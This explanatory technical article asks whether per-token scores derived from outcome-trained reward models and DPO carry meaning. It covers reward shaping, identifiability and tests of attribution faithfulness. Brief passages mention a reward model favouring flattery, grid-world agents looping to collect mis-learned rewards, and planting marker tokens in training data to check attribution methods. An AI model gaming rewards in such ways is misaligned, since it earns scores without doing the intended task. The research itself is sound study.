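# Do token-level scores from outcome-trained reward models mean anything?

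## Where do token-level scores come from?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Developers train it on judgments about whole responses, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly, most often in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Language models write in tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one, and a response can contain thousands. A score for the whole response doesn't show how much each token contributed to it. Researchers have found several ways to get a number for every token from a reward model trained only on whole responses. The meaning of these token-level scores depends on both the method used to get them and the reward model's training.

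### One label for a whole response

A reward model usually starts as a language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers took a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, removed the last layer, which produces next-token predictions, and trained the rest to output a single number. Hired labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking gives pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The labels are noisy, since two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time.

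The usual loss for such pairs comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another at its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rewrites each strength as the exponential of a score r, which turns that chance into a function of the gap between scores:

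P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A gap of 2 between the scores of two responses corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance. The loss depends only on these gaps, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. The OpenAI team shifted its scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero.

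A reward model computes an internal vector at each token, and in the standard left-to-right design that vector depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far. The label applies to the whole response, and only the last vector reflects all of it, so the loss uses the model's output only at the last token, normally an end-of-text marker. The scoring layer is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so anyone can also apply it to the earlier vectors to get a score at each token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) points out that standard practice discards these earlier scores in both training and use. Their meaning is in doubt because the loss never applies to them directly.

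### The other kind of outcome training

"Outcome-trained" also covers a different recipe, in which the loss does reach every token. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a "verifier" to predict that label after every token of the solution. Lambert gives the loss in its now-common form:

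loss = −(1/n) Σₜ [ z log pₜ + (1 − z) log(1 − pₜ) ]

The label z is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, n is the number of tokens, and pₜ is the probability of success that the model predicts at token t. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead of the logarithms and found that the choice made little difference.

Every token of a successful solution has the target 1, even a token in a mistaken step that later text repaired. The model therefore learns how often a given beginning led to a correct end, not which steps are sound. If 70% of the training solutions that start a certain way succeed, the loss at that point is lowest when pₜ is 0.7. The last-token loss sets no target for tokens in the middle of a response.

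The term "outcome reward model" doesn't reliably distinguish the two recipes. It most properly names the every-token kind, but Lambert notes that some authors use it for any model that judges final correctness. Some papers train with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, which is still last-token training. A hybrid recipe averages the model's raw outputs over all tokens and compares only the average with the label. Process reward models are not outcome reward models, because they need labels on individual steps.

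### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning has precise terms for describing what a token contributes. In the notation of *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit, the state sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens written before position t, and the action is the next token, yₜ. Appending this token to the text gives the next state, sₜ₊₁. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is R, the score for the whole response.

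A policy, written π, gives each possible next token a probability in each state. A language model is a policy. Three further quantities depend on π.

- The value V(s) is the expected final reward from an unfinished response s when π writes the rest.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected final reward when the next token is a and π writes everything after it.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better the expected outcome is after token a than on average at that point.

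Text generation makes these simpler than they are in most of reinforcement learning. Appending a token involves no chance, and no reward arrives along the way, so the action value of a token is just the value of the text that now includes it. The advantage therefore equals a change in value:

A(sₜ, yₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A token has a negative advantage if the response was likelier to turn out well before it than after it. How negative depends on who writes the rest. A weak model that states a wrong product will probably carry it through to the answer, while a model that checks its own work may well recover, and the same token then costs less. Without a named policy, a token's advantage has no definite size. (Practical RLHF also subtracts a small penalty at each token for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this training. The definitions above leave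 the penalty out.)

### Four ways to read a number off each token

The most direct method runs the reward model on unfinished text. Its output on a response cut off after token t is the prefix score, and the prefix difference is the change when one more token arrives:

dₜ = r(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these differences as rewards in training. One pass through the reward model yields all of them, and they add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the bare prompt. They have the same form as the advantage formula, with prefix scores in place of values. But they can be interpreted as advantages only if the prefix score is an expectation of the final score, which Nikulkov treats as a property that extra training has to instill.

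A second source needs no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces r(x, y) with β times the log of the ratio between two probabilities of the response: the one under the model in training and the one under the reference policy. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to that reference. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, the implicit reward:

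β log [ π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ]

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpret these terms within the decision process above. In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) obtain the same kind of score without preference pairs, by training the log ratio on single responses marked correct or incorrect.

Value heads come out of reinforcement learning itself. PPO, the algorithm behind the original InstructGPT models, trains a second network alongside the policy, the value model, to predict the final reward from each state. The value head is the output layer that turns this network's internal vector at each token into a number. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI team started the value model from its reward model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the loss as a squared error. When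 the target is the observed final reward, it is

loss = Σₜ ( v(sₜ) − R )²

and the change v(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ) estimates the advantage of token yₜ. A verifier of the kind that Cobbe and colleagues built has nearly the same form, and they describe it as a token-level value function. The two differ in whose continuations they learn from. The verifier studies a fixed collection of solutions, whereas the value head keeps learning from the policy as it changes.

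Attribution starts from the finished response and divides the model's output among its input tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's attribution as the drop in reward when a blank token takes its place:

Iₜ = R(E) − R(E with eₜ replaced by e₀) ≈ ∇R · (eₜ − e₀)

E is the list of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's input. The embedding of token t is eₜ, and e₀ is the embedding of the blank, for which Wu and colleagues use the padding token. The exact version requires one run of the reward model per token. The approximation on the right uses the gradient ∇R, the rate at which the reward changes as eₜ changes. One forward and one backward pass compute it for all tokens. Wu and colleagues apply the formula to a process reward model, but it works for any reward model with gradients.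 Other attribution methods use attention weights or Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff.

Attribution is also the only one of the four scores that depends on the whole response, so an early token can gain or lose importance because of something written much later. The other three scores for a token depend only on the text up to and including that token.

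### One slip, four verdicts

Suppose the prompt is "What is 4 × 3 + 5?" and the response is "4 × 3 = 13, total 18". The multiplication is wrong, since 4 × 3 is 12 and the answer should be 17, but the response adds 13 and 5 correctly. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In this example, the reward model scores the prompt alone at 0.2, the DPO-trained model has β = 0.1, and the value head, which predicts the chance of a correct answer, starts at 0.90.

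| Token | Prefix score | Prefix difference | Implicit reward | Value head | Change in value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | +0.1 |
| × | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.00 | 0.91 | +0.01 | +0.1 |
| = | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.01 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 13 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.76 | −0.2 |
| , | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.02 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.0 |
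| total | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.05 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.0 |
| 18 | −1.2 | −0.9 | +0.01 | 0.01 | −0.11 | −1.1 |
| end marker | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | – |

The value head and the implicit reward put nearly all the blame on "13". An implicit reward of −0.30 at this β means that the DPO-trained model gives "13" about a twentieth of the probability that the reference policy gives it. Neither model finds "18" surprising once "13" stands on the page, so that token's implicit reward is close to zero. Attribution singles out "18" instead: with a blank in its place, this imaginary reward model's score would rise from −1.5 to −0.4. The prefix differences split the blame between the two numbers and also reward the comma, for no evident reason. (The end marker has no attribution here because the model's score comes from that position.)

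All four columns could be correct computations. They measure different things, and a real case may well be less tidy than this one.

### What people use the scores for

Most of the demand for token-level scores comes from training. Standard RLHF gives its reward at the last token, and GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, gives every token in a response the same credit. Zhang cites an average of about 23,000 tokens per response for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, so one bad step and thousands of sound ones can receive the same penalty. Li and colleagues give a shorter example in which a model, asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, answers "Yes" and then restates the claim in full. The first word answers the question, but the reward of 0.8 goes to the end marker.

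Besides prefix differences, recent methods use gradients to try to supply denser rewards. Wu and colleagues divide each step's reward among its tokens using only the size of each token's attribution. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to tokens where the direction that would raise the reward agrees with the direction in which a training update would push the policy. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a similar attribution for a language model acting as judge, using the probability of its verdict in place of a reward.

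Scores can also steer a model while it writes, with no further training. For each candidate next token, the decoding method that Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, examine adds a multiple of the prefix score to the token's log-probability:

log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) + β r(x, y₁…yₜ)

The system then either picks the candidate with the highest total or samples from the candidates. Rashid and colleagues object that a reward model trained only on full responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones.

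Other users want to read the scores. Cobbe and colleagues colored each token of a solution from red to green by the verifier's confidence, to show readers where it seemed to go wrong. Auditors use the scores to study the reward model more than the response. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* makes an early case for such audits and prints one public model's score for each successive prefix of a sentence about walking a dog. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, divides a reward among the network's internal components, with a warning that this kind of attribution is purely observational. To learn what would happen without a component, an auditor has to intervene on it.

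### Three claims that a score might support

These users need different things from a token-level score. Claims about predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution each need separate evidence, and Zhang warns against merging the three into one unspecified quantity called "credit".

The first is faithfulness, which means that the score reflects what actually moved the reward model's output. Faithfulness is judged only against the reward model, even if that model is flawed. If the model rewards flattery, faithful scores will be high for flattering words, and an auditor would count that as a success.

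A token-level score tracks value if it matches the measured change in expected outcome that the token caused, given a stated policy for writing the rest of the text. Researchers can measure that change with rollout estimates, which average the final rewards of many continuations sampled from the same point. Such scores are most useful for dense rewards and guided decoding.

The third claim is that token-level scores agree with span labels, which are people's marks on the stretch of text that contains an error. A tool that highlights mistakes for a reader depends on this agreement.

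In the invented response, a person would mark "13" as the mistake and might leave "18" unmarked, since 13 + 5 is 18. Value also falls mainly at "13". But if the reward model only checks the final number, a faithful score has to be concentrated on "18", and a user looking for the original mistake would see that as a failure.

Value labels and span labels can also disagree. In the response "4 × 3 = 13, no, 12, total 17", a person can mark "13" as an error, but if the policy reliably catches such slips, the chance of a correct answer barely changes when "13" appears. Conversely, if the policy picks a valid but laborious method, its chance of finishing correctly drops even though there is no error to mark.

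## Does training on outcomes fix the score of each token?

Suppose a model is trained on unlimited comparisons of whole responses and predicts every preference with exactly the right probability. Its scores for whole responses are then fixed, apart from one constant per prompt, but its token-level scores may not be. The loss of a standard reward model doesn't constrain its scores for prefixes. In a DPO-trained model, however, each token's implicit reward has only one possible value under ideal conditions. That value measures how the token changed the response's prospects under a particular policy, not whether the token was right.

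### Prefix scores are free

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign any score at all to a partial one. For any unfinished response y₁…yₜ and any number v, some model with the lowest possible loss has

r(x, y₁…yₜ) = v

In the proof, the score of each prefix is the sum of the rewards for its tokens. The preference data determine these sums only for complete responses. The sums for shorter prefixes and the individual token rewards are unknown, which leaves more unknowns than equations.

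A more direct argument reaches the same result. The loss contains r only at complete responses. Take a model with the lowest loss, change its output on one unfinished text from 0.3 to −40, and the loss stays exactly where it was. (The end marker matters here, because it makes the complete response "Yes" a different text from the "Yes" that opens a longer answer. Without it, comparisons of short responses would constrain the scores of some prefixes.)

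Rashid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a reward model gives zero to every token except the last, which receives the whole score. This model fits the preferences perfectly. But a decoder guided by it would add zero to every candidate token before the last, so it would match the reference policy exactly until then. RLHF, by contrast, generally changes the probabilities at every position.

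The theorem treats the model as a table with a separate entry for each text. A real network computes all its outputs with the same weights, so training on complete responses also changes its outputs on unfinished ones. Those outputs may be sensible, since a response without its last sentence looks much like a complete one. But the theorem rules out a guarantee that they will be, so we have to measure how a given network behaves.

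Developers can get a guarantee by giving the unfinished text a target of its own, as the verifiers trained at every token do. Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry loss but apply it to pairs of prefixes, each of which inherits the label of the response it came from. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores then satisfy

σ( r(x, prefix 1) − r(x, prefix 2) ) = P( response 1 beats response 2 | prefix 1, prefix 2 )

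The probability on the right is a frequency in the preference dataset, so the score now depends on how the responses in that dataset happen to continue. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) construct a case with three comparisons in which the opening of the best response scores lower than the opening of the second-best. The best response beats the second-best, which beats two poor responses that share their opening with the best. At the token where the best and second-best responses diverge, the best response's opening has one win and two losses, so the model gives it a one-in-three chance of beating the second-best response's opening.

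### Moving reward from token to token

Reinforcement learning has an exact description of this kind of freedom, called potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with Φ = 0 once the response is finished. Then change the reward for each token to

r′(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

When the new rewards are added up along a response, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the first one survives:

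Σₜ r′(sₜ, yₜ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, yₜ) − Φ(s₀)

The state s₀ is the bare prompt, so the totals for two responses to the same prompt shift by the same amount, which leaves the gap between them and the Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. Every policy's expected total also shifts by that amount, so the best policy stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the classic 1999 paper on this result, also proves the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, only shaping and positive linear transformations are sure to preserve the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues call two token rewards equivalent if shaping turns one into the other.

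For text, this equivalence class includes every way of splitting the totals among tokens. A state is the whole text so far, so each state has only one history, and Φ can depend on anything in it. Given any two ways of splitting the same total for every response, Φ can therefore be the running difference between them. That difference is zero at the start and end of each response, and adding it as a potential turns one split into the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the corresponding result for general environments, where different histories can lead to the same state. There, shaping and positive rescaling of the rewards correspond exactly to shifting and rescaling the totals.

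More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of a reward function each kind of data can recover if the supply is infinite. Comparisons of whole trajectories, which for a language model are whole responses, leave shaping undetermined, and so do exact numerical totals. A developer who replaced noisy preferences with a perfect score for every response would learn the constant for each prompt but nothing more about the tokens.

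Comparisons of trajectory fragments do fix the reward of every possible step, because they include comparisons between a single step and no step. For text, labelers would have to say whether one word in its context is better than no word. The result also assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward it contains.

### How DPO divides the reward

The per-token terms of DPO's implicit reward also add up to a whole-response score, so they are another way to split that score across tokens. Rafailov and colleagues derive which split they give, starting from an arbitrary token reward r and the usual RLHF objective, which maximizes total reward while penalizing distance from the reference policy.

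The derivation starts with the action value. Part of the penalty enters it as a term for the reference policy's probability:

Q*(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + β log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁)

V* is the value under the best policy for this objective, and is zero for a finished response. The rest of the penalty acts as a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. Because of that bonus, the best policy doesn't always take the token with the highest action value. It spreads its choices according to

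π*(yₜ | sₜ) = exp( [ Q*(sₜ, yₜ) − V*(sₜ) ] / β )

These probabilities must sum to one over all possible next tokens a, which determines V*. With the expression for Q* put in, this gives

V*(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp( [ r(s, a) + V*(s followed by a) ] / β )

This is a "soft" value: a kind of average over the tokens that the reference policy might write next, in which the better outcomes count for more than their share. The last step is to take the logarithm of π*, substitute the expression for Q*, and move the reference term to the left:

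β log [ π*(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ] = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

The left side is the implicit reward, and the right side is the original reward after shaping, with the soft value as the potential. Summed over a response, the shaped reward equals the original total minus V*(s₀), and the V*(s₀) term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. This leaves the ordinary DPO loss, which can therefore be interpreted token by token even though it compares only whole responses.

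In the usual setup, the original reward is zero until the response ends. The score of each token except the last is then the change in soft value it caused, and the last token's score is the final reward minus the soft value just before it.

Rafailov and colleagues call the right side the optimal advantage, but its zero point differs from that of an ordinary advantage. An ordinary advantage averages zero over the tokens that its policy would choose. The implicit reward, averaged over the tokens that the reference policy would choose, is

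−β KL( π_ref ‖ π* )

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The average is therefore below zero wherever the two models differ, and a mildly negative score can belong to a perfectly ordinary token. Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula to explain a puzzle in DPO training. If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, as they often do, the implicit rewards of those same responses tend to fall.

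### A two-token example

Let a response have two tokens. The first is A or B, and the reference policy gives each a 50% chance. The second makes the response a success, with reward 1, or a failure, with reward 0. Under the reference policy, success follows A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. With β = 1, the soft values are

- after A: log(0.8e + 0.2) = 0.865
- after B: log(0.2e + 0.8) = 0.295
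- at the start: log(0.5e^0.865 + 0.5e^0.295) = 0.620

So A scores 0.865 − 0.620 = +0.245, and B scores 0.295 − 0.620 = −0.325. The table compares these scores with two other sets of token rewards that fit the same preferences. One puts the whole reward on the last token, and the other is deliberately perverse.

| Token | Ideal DPO | All on the last token | Perverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.245 | 0 | −5 |
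| success after A | +0.135 | 1 | +6 |
| failure after A | −0.865 | 0 | +5 |
| B | −0.325 | 0 | +5 |
| success after B | +0.705 | 1 | −4 |
| failure after B | −0.295 | 0 | −5 |

In every column, a success totals exactly 1 more than a failure, so it wins 73% of comparisons with a failure, and the two kinds of success have equal totals. Under ideal DPO, both successes total 0.380. The route through B starts with a negative score, which the final score offsets. The final score for success is about five times as high after B as after A, because success was much less likely after B.

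A standard reward model could produce any of these columns as its prefix differences. No amount of data on whole responses would be evidence against the perverse column, which gives the better opening a lower score than the worse one.

### Why ideal DPO has only one answer

A log ratio of probabilities can't take arbitrary values. In every state the next-token probabilities sum to one, so the implicit rewards r′ must satisfy

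Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp( r′(s, a) / β ) = 1

Only one potential makes this true everywhere. Φ is zero for finished responses, so the condition at the last token determines Φ one step earlier, and so on back to the prompt. The result is V*. In the example, a DPO-trained model can't produce the column that puts everything on the last token, because its "probabilities" after A would add up to 0.8e + 0.2, or 237%. The original DPO paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), contains the same argument for whole responses. Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, only one makes the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

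If the comparisons cover all responses, they determine the ideal model's probability for each one. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that start with it, and a next-token probability is the ratio of two such sums. In the example, A has a probability of 63.9% and B has 36.1%.

But the reward DPO selects from the class may not be the one people had in mind. Labelers who cared only about the last token could have the same preferences over whole responses as labelers who penalized one particular wrong word. Ideal DPO would then return the same token scores for both groups.

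The argument fails on real datasets because they contain only a few responses per prompt. Suppose the only comparison in the example is between a success after A and a failure after B, and labelers choose the success 73% of the time. Fitting this requires a gap of 1 between the two totals, which the model can produce in many ways. It could raise A from 50% to 73.1% and leave the second token's probabilities unchanged, so that A scores +0.380 and B scores −0.620. Or it could keep A and B at 50%, raise success after A to 90%, and cut failure after B from 80% to about 33%, so that A and B both score zero. The two models fit the data equally well, but only one gives the first token a nonzero score. Which one training produces depends on the network and the optimizer.

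Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that how close the learned advantage comes to the true one depends on the training data. Their demonstration with a wrong salary in a summary is separate from the proof. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) concede in *Se-DPO* that the token-level split isn't unique under reward shaping. They adopt the log ratio as a convention because it is reproducible for a fixed pair of models.

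Experiments by Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the scores are unsettled for much of a training run. Their method weights each token by a learned function of the size of its implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty. Of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training, only 33.6% were still there at the end. They interpret this as early noise that fades. The ranking does become more stable, but stability within one run doesn't show whether a second run, trained on other comparisons, would rank the same tokens highest.

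### An average of the model's own reward

There is a related result that needs no ideal optimum. Let r_θ(y) be the total implicit reward that a trained model π_θ gives to a complete response. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after t tokens satisfies

Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ β log [ π_θ(yᵢ | sᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ | sᵢ) ] = β log E[ exp( r_θ(y) / β ) ]

where the expectation E is over all the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. The running total is thus an exponential average of the rewards that the model itself would give to the finished responses.

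Yuan and colleagues prove this by induction from the last token backward, but there is also a shorter, direct proof. By definition, exp(r_θ(y)/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. Averaging over reference continuations multiplies each ratio by the reference probability of that continuation, which cancels the same factor in the denominator. This leaves the ratio for the prefix times the sum of π_θ's probabilities over all continuations. That sum is one, so the average equals the ratio for the prefix.

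This proof doesn't depend on how the models were trained. The identity holds for any two language models that finish their responses, provided the reference policy can write everything that the other can. If π_θ were a model of Elizabethan verse, for example, the running totals would be exact exponential averages of a reward for sounding Elizabethan. The identity does guarantee that a DPO-trained model's scores for unfinished text agree with its scores for complete responses, which standard prefix scores don't guarantee. But it doesn't show that r_θ is right. If the model overrates long, wrong solutions, its score for a prefix will include those inflated scores in the average.

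An exponential average also isn't a plain one. Yuan and colleagues show that it lies between the plain average of r_θ over reference continuations and the highest r_θ that any continuation can reach. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. The two-token example shows how much this can matter. With the same rewards and the same reference policy, the ideal scores are:

| β | Score of A | Score of B |
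|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.295 | −0.304 |
| 1 | +0.245 | −0.325 |
| 0.1 | +0.047 | −0.092 |

When β is very small, both scores are close to zero because success is still possible after either token. The developers' choice of β therefore changes how much credit a token gets, even though the preferences are the same.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the average and the maximum score of sampled continuations could be more accurate than either. The average underrates a good step when the policy is too weak to finish a hard problem, and the maximum overrates a bad step that one lucky continuation rescues. They may be right, but both bounds are built from r_θ, so a value between them isn't necessarily close to the real chance of success.

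### Whose prospects?

In all these formulas, the reference policy writes the rest of the response. Suppose developers improve that policy so that responses succeed 80% of the time after B, as they already do after A. The soft values after A and B are then equal, so both tokens score zero. B's penalty of 0.325 disappears even though neither the token nor the final reward has changed.

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid and colleagues treat such dependence as a defect. In their example, the best response has a reward of 6 and shares its opening with a response worth −6. The reference policy finishes this opening in either way with equal probability, so its value is 0. A different opening always leads to a response worth 4. A decoder that follows expected rewards under the reference policy will therefore turn away from the best response. Since the purpose of guidance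 is to improve on the reference policy, they argue, the guide shouldn't depend on how badly that policy continues. They propose to score each prefix by the best response that it could still become:

V(s) = maxₐ V(s followed by a)

Under this rule, the opening of the best response has a value of 6. The rule makes sense for a decoder that keeps choosing well, but 0 is the better forecast if the reference policy writes the rest unaided. Taking the maximum also makes it harder to assign blame. In the two-token example, A and B would both have a value of 1, and a token would lose credit only if it made success impossible.

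Neither rule measures correctness. B could begin a sound but laborious method and still score −0.325. If A were an unsound shortcut that happens to give the right answer on 80% of such problems, it would still score +0.245, and no further data or training would change that score.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

So far the argument has assumed that people prefer whichever response has more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, doubt this for short segments of behavior. In their example, each step has a reward of −1, so any two-step segment totals −2. One such segment follows the best possible path, while another leaves the agent four points worse off than the best path would. People would surely prefer the first, even though the totals are equal. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge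 by regret, which is how far the choices fell short of the best available. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its steps' optimal advantages.

If people judge this way, a model fitted to comparisons of segments learns the optimal advantage of each step, which its designers mistake for a reward. In the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, such comparisons would fix the reward, but in this case they would fix the advantage instead.

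The mistake is less harmful than it sounds. An exact optimal advantage is the original reward shaped with the optimal value as the potential, so it keeps the same best policies. It is also easy to learn from, because the best action in every state scores zero and an agent can simply pick the highest-scoring action without planning ahead.

Errors in the learned scores can still make an agent behave badly. An agent that adds up the scores as rewards may go around in circles to collect them if the best score in some states is slightly above zero, or hurry to finish if it is slightly below. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds, comparing agents that added up the scores with agents that picked the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and in 73 of these the best total available from a loop predicted which would do better.

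*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, proves a similar ambiguity. Adding a constant to the reward of every step can leave the preference probabilities unchanged but change whether finishing early gives a higher total reward. With token rewards, such a constant would favor longer or shorter responses, depending on its sign. It cancels out in comparisons between segments of equal length but can be detected by comparing whole responses of different lengths.

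Total reward and regret predict identical preferences between whole responses to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues show that this holds whenever transitions are deterministic, the two trajectories start in the same state, and both run to the end. Standard preference data for language models meet all three conditions, so such data can't show whether token-level scores are rewards or advantages.

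Knox and colleagues reinterpret the training of systems such as ChatGPT as learning an advantage, but they treat a whole response within a conversation as the action and take no position on single tokens. Their result therefore doesn't show that the differences between a reward model's prefix scores are token advantages.

The distinction still matters when reading the scores, because a reward of zero means that a step earned nothing, while an optimal advantage of zero means that no better step was available. Every step of a flawless proof would have an optimal advantage of zero. A reader who mistook those zeros for rewards would wrongly conclude that none of the steps contributed anything.

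## How can a token score be tested?

Outcome training does not determine most token-level scores, so researchers have to test them separately for faithfulness, value tracking and agreement with span labels.

Accuracy on whole responses doesn't show that a reward model's token scores are meaningful. One of Nikulkov's standard reward models ranks 90% of complete pairs correctly but only 50% of half-finished ones, which is no better than chance. A single response with its tokens colored by score is also weak evidence, because a reader who sees only one set of scores may have no reason to doubt them. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four common attribution methods on the same sentiment classifier and sentence. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle.

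### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argues that researchers often confuse the two. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a program that gives a German translation a score of 0.8. One explanation for the score is that the verb is wrong but the meaning is still clear. Another is that the first two words have eight letters in total. A translator would find the first explanation more convincing, but if the program counts letters, only the second is faithful.

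Span labels can't test faithfulness because they record what a person thinks the model should have noticed. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by how much an explanation helps its users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks.

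### Deleting tokens

The usual test of faithfulness removes tokens and runs the model again. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two standard measures on text classifiers. Written for a reward model, they are

comprehensiveness = r(full response) − r(response without the top-scoring tokens)

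sufficiency = r(full response) − r(top-scoring tokens alone)

If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens should lower the reward a lot, and keeping only those tokens should lower it only a little. Removing tokens with negative scores should raise the reward.

Both measures work best when tokens contribute to the score independently, which they often don't. Suppose a reward model gives the same bonus however many times a response apologizes, and a response apologizes twice. Deleting either apology alone doesn't change the score, so each looks irrelevant, but deleting both removes the bonus. The test can also be circular. Wu and colleagues' attribution formula estimates the effect of replacing a token with a blank, so a test that inserts the same blank partly repeats the calculation.

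More seriously, removing tokens produces text unlike the fluent responses a reward model is trained on, so the score may fall because the text is broken, whichever tokens are missing. Hase and colleagues give an extreme case in which a classifier learns the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with a mask symbol creates an input that never appeared in training. The classifier's output for that symbol depends largely on its starting weights and the random seed, yet every word's importance is measured against that output.

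Hase and colleagues propose training on each example twice with the same label, once whole and once with most of its tokens removed. This lowered their classifiers' accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The method doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a finished reward model, because retraining would produce a different model. The auditor can at least compare deleting the tokens being tested with deleting the same number of random tokens, since that breaks the text too.

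### Planting a known cause

Bastings and colleagues avoid having to guess what influenced the model's output by adding artificial examples to a sentiment or toxicity dataset. Each example is a real text with special marker tokens inserted at random places, and the markers alone determine its label. In the simplest version, one marker means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder version, the order of two markers determines the label.

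Two checks confirm that a model trained on the mixture relies on the markers. It should be almost perfectly accurate on new texts whose labels follow the markers, and a model trained only on the original data should be at chance on the same texts. In the experiments, the first model's accuracy was at least 99.7% and the second's was 50%. A faithful attribution method should put the markers at the top of its ranking. Precision@k is the share of the top k tokens that are markers, where k is the number of markers that matter. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find them all. If a method ranks one of two markers first, its precision is 50% whether the other is third or thirtieth, but its mean rank is higher when the other is thirtieth.

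For a reward model, a tester could insert a marker into randomly chosen responses and label those responses as preferred in its training data. If the scoring method then picks out the marker, it can find a cause of that kind, but it may still fail on slightly harder cases. One method's precision fell from 100% to 35% when the label depended on two tokens together. A planted marker is also an unusually clean cause, whereas an ordinary reward may come from many weak influences spread over the text.

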